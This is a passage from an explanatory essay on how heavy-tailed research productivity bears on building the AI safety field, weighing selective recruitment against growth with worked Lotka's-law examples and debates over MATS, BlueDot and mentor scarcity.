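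The random timing also limits how much anyone can learn early. If a researcher will eventually write 20 papers, there is a one-in-four chance that the best is among the first five. According to the series, machine learning PhD students at top universities publish a median of two lead-author papers at top conferences in five or six years. For a student who will eventually write 20, the chance that the best is among those two is one in ten. Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra (2017) observe that funding agencies and hiring committees still want to make such forecasts.

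Scientists' best papers don't cluster towards the end of their careers, as they would if early success steadily raised the impact of each later paper. Cumulative advantage therefore probably works in other ways, such as by helping successful people publish more or by affecting who stays in research. The study could not fully test the second possibility, because it covered scientists with long careers and sustained publication. It also provides weaker evidence about scientists at the extreme top, who are too few to influence the fit much and for whom early success might matter more. Q isn't a pure measure of ability either, since a scientist who spends a whole career at well-funded institutions would also have a stable advantage.

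## What heavy tails imply for building the AI safety field

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and about 100 on non-technical work such as governance. He did this by listing the organisations in the field and estimating the number of researchers at each. In his model, the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. He then applied Price's law and concluded that the field's output would grow only linearly while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

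Price's law doesn't support this inference, because it describes how papers are divided among authors, not the total number of papers. In the idealised case from which the square root follows, N authors write about N ln N papers, so doubling a field of 300 people would multiply its output by about 2.2. The arithmetic is also wrong, because even if output did rise with the square root of the number of researchers, exponential growth in researchers would still produce exponential growth in output. A field growing by 28% a year would increase its output by about 13% a year, since √1.28 is about 1.13.

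A commenter called puffymist pointed out that Price's law fits real data poorly, citing Nicholls's study among others, and recommended Lotka's law. McAleese rewrote the passage and fitted Lotka's law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, getting an exponent of 2.3. If 80 people write one post each, the formula gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. Doubling the number of people with one post also doubles the number with two, three or more, and therefore the total number of posts.

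That result follows from assuming that newcomers' output will have the same distribution as that of people already in the field. It doesn't depend on the exponent or the type of distribution. Much of the later debate is about whether the assumption holds.

McAleese cautioned that more posts need not mean more progress. He expected extra researchers to help if the field could divide large problems into parts that people could work on in parallel. Even if quality matters more than volume, he added, a larger field should contain more talented people.

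McAleese's 2025 update put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Technical staff had grown faster than his old model predicted, reaching 620 in the dataset rather than 484. McAleese agreed with a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley who objected that the estimate counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many who do safety research elsewhere, especially in universities.

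### The argument for selectivity

The case for seeking out a few exceptional people, rather than training large numbers, rests on four premises:

1. Impact is heavy-tailed.
2. The gaps come from lasting differences between people, and not mainly from luck, funding or collaborators.
3. Someone can recognise those differences before the work exists.
4. Places, money or mentors are scarce, so accepting one person means turning away another.

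The argument for selective programmes depends on all four assumptions. If luck produces the tail, supporting more people would produce more great results. If funding and collaborators produce it, more people should get good funding and good collaborators. If nobody can recognise talent early, a selective programme spends effort on selection but still gets a random sample. And if places are plentiful, a programme can accept the best applicants and many of the others too.

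A worked example shows how much depends on recognising talent. Suppose that 10,000 people could become safety researchers and that their output would follow Lotka's law with an exponent of 2.5. By the formula for shares, the top fraction q of this pool would produce q^(1/3) of its total output. Let the least productive person produce one unit, which makes the average three. (These figures, like the other calculations in this section, do not come from a published source.)

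| Recruitment | Output of the first 500 | Output of the next 500 | Effect of doubling the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,500 | 1,500 | +100% |
| Best first | about 11,050 | about 2,870 | +26% |

With perfect selection, the first 500 recruits produce more than seven times as much as a random 500. Doubling the field to 1,000 then raises total output by only 26%, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26, but the second 500 still produce almost twice as much as a random 500 would. Perfect selection is therefore a reason to recruit the best people first, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping at 500.

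The size of the pool matters even more than the number of places. If outreach doubled the pool to 20,000 people with the same spread of ability, and the field still had 500 places, output would rise by 59% under perfect selection. This is a strong reason for a selective field to make itself widely known.

### Whether anyone can recognise talent in advance

Real recruitment falls somewhere between the two rows of the table, depending on how predictable talent is. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed research on this from several disciplines in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), distinguishing performance measured in hindsight from performance that could have been predicted. In hindsight, the top 1% account for between 4% and more than 80% of output in the heavy-tailed fields they looked at. For simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the figure is 3% to 3.7%.

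Predicted performance usually has a thinner tail than actual performance, because luck contributes to results but not to forecasts. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary for 80,000 Hours, Todd gives the example of a lottery, where winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance of winning.

Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence of a predictable tail in science. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. But they noted that a correlation doesn't show how heavy the predictable part of the tail is. Their best guess was that this part is moderately to extremely heavy in much complex work, though they called this debatable and were slightly less confident in it after their review.

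The citation data in the Pragmatic AI Safety series roughly show the gap between identifying top researchers in hindsight and predicting them from early results. The table below assumes that citations per researcher follow a lognormal distribution fitted to the top 1%'s share, and that early and later results have a correlation of 0.55, the figure given in the series.

| Size of the chosen group | Share of citations if chosen in hindsight | If chosen on early results | If chosen at random |
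|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of researchers | 36% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% of researchers | 75% | 42% | 10% |

Choosing 1% of researchers by their early record captures about ten times as many citations as choosing at random, but less than a third as many as choosing with hindsight. Programmes for newcomers probably do worse, because the correlation was measured among people who had already led papers at top conferences, which few applicants to a training programme have done.

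Less precise forecasts can still be useful. A commenter on the review cited a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. In the summary, Todd recommends that employers invest heavily in advertising and selection where performance is both heavy-tailed and partly predictable, which fits the calculation about pool size.

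Another commenter doubted that citations measure what a funder is paying for. The leading scientist in an area may collect most of the credit even when the next-best person's work is nearly as good. In that case, a thousandfold gap in citations would not justify spending a thousand times as much on the leader.

### Proven researchers and wide portfolios

In the second post of the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and Woodside advise readers to pay most attention to researchers who have already shown that they can have extreme impact. When a project has no results yet, they would defer to the researcher's track record, with some benefit of the doubt for younger people. In the third post, they recommend funding many projects that each have a reasonable chance of a very large effect. They think a few grants will probably produce most of the impact, but that funding only those is often infeasible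 because nobody can fully identify them beforehand.

These recommendations mostly apply to different decisions. One is about whose judgement to trust, and the other about how a whole field should spread its resources, which still leaves individual researchers free to specialise.

They conflict over newcomers, who have no track record and are the people training programmes must choose among. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves describe the selection of PhD students as very noisy for this reason, so their case for sampling widely seems the stronger guide here. They also want the share of machine learning research related to safety to rise from about 2% to more than 30%, which would take more than a handful of proven researchers.

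The third post compares this approach to an investment portfolio. A commenter objected that investors give up some expected return to reduce variance, whereas AI safety researchers want to minimize the probability of catastrophe and have little reason to care about variance in itself. The objection is sound, but there are other reasons to diversify. Each extra person in a crowded research area may add less than the last, and early results can show which areas deserve more people.

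### Targeted outreach or growth

In 2025 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued for narrower outreach. He wrote that he used to attribute the success of the field's early members partly to luck, but had come to believe that some people are much better than others. So he had lost interest in recruiting many people and hoping for a good result, and wanted instead to reach the very best without watering down the message. He thought people who need a softened message or social reassurance can seldom think clearly about the subject, though he admitted that he had needed a lot of reassurance himself.

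Ngo's main evidence is that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined very early. This could reflect talent, but early members also had more time and less competition. One commenter noted that about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, which suggests that friends influenced one another. Another accepted that a few people make most of the progress but favoured communicating widely, because filtering for the best people takes a lot of resources and is error-prone. Without wide communication, even very good people may never hear of the central ideas.

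80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) treats heavy tails as a reason to grow the field, since the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people join. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few who meet the requirements, and the best candidate is often much better than the second-best. The article's main example is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of these workers 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

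The 10% is an illustrative assumption. The calculation also values every career equally, which is a poor approximation if impact is heavy-tailed. The figure of nearly 1,000 is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of 1,100 people in the whole field unless their definitions differ.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, also favours growth. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of that team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% listed something the team funded among their top four career influences, and a quarter listed a university group.

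The survey is good evidence that such programmes influence careers, but weaker evidence of how much. As Bergal acknowledges, the respondents came partly from organisations that do this kind of work, and they knew its funder was asking. People who tried a programme and left the field would also be largely missing from the sample.

The condition that the friend be equally talented matters when output is heavy-tailed. In the example with 10,000 people, an average member of the top 500 would have to recruit seven or eight random people from the pool to match their own output. Bergal's advice mostly avoids this difficulty because it is meant for people who only just get hired by large organisations, not the field's leading researchers.

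Recruitment can also backfire. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, recruit between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious effect was on one participant, who became interested in AI safety, left a job outside machine learning, and went to OpenAI to work on making AI more capable.

### Dilution and the quality of recruits

MATS, a leading training programme, pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads it, wants the field to give more status and support to people who found organisations and training programmes. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that mentor applications to MATS are growing by 50% a year, while the number of researchers who go on to work in the field is growing by only 25%. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder.

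An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement on the grounds that it would dilute the field. Kidd replies that grantmakers and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and he expects a larger field to have more impact even if the average researcher is weaker. The earlier example shows this is possible, since doubling the field under perfect selection lowers average output from 22 units to 14 but raises total output by 26%. Dilution reduces total output only if weaker recruits hinder stronger researchers or use up resources those researchers need.

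One critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, argued that people whom the field tries to filter out will feel entitled to its resources and oppose the filter. He expects some of them to try to weaken the field's judgement to get in, and the signals that evaluators rely on to become less informative. If he is right, talent will become harder to predict as the field grows, and the gains from selection will shrink.

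The same critic said that the typical MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half of recent participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this, reporting that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process, and that ratings may have risen because more mentors now want only machine learning skills.

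A person who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth also had more very weak participants. They thought most participants in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk.

Kidd and his critic largely measure different things. Kidd gives more weight to the ability to run experiments, and the critic to understanding of the overall problem. Participants could have improved in one and declined in the other. Kidd suggested comparing what participants in different programmes achieve over the long term, which would be much better evidence than acceptance rates or impressions.

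### Scarce mentors and automated research

Mentors are the clearest example of a scarce resource in the field. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality suffers, so organisations are extremely selective and prefer recruits who need little supervision. These findings are interviewees' impressions rather than measurements, but BlueDot's research found the same shortage.

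Training more juniors doesn't relieve the shortage of mentors in the short run. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. But today's juniors are the main source of future mentors, so a field that accepts only people who already work independently may save its mentors' time now and have too few mentors later.

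Mentors also provide much of the evidence about who is talented. The people MATS Research interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with them, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some nevertheless wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Shorter trials judge each candidate less accurately, so the best length depends on how quickly talent becomes visible.

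AI systems that do research make the number of researchers a worse predictor of output. One person directing many AI agents may produce more than a team did before, so output depends increasingly on computing power and on how well people choose and check the agents' work. According to MATS Research, senior engineers already use these tools much more effectively than juniors, who often accept poor code uncritically. Automation could therefore make each person more productive while widening the productivity gaps between people.

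One commenter on Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. The commenter would therefore already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Others replied that people in AI safety have most of their impact through work other than research, and that newcomers can use the same AI systems to learn faster. Bergal added that many people start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruitment is worthwhile even if AI advances very quickly.
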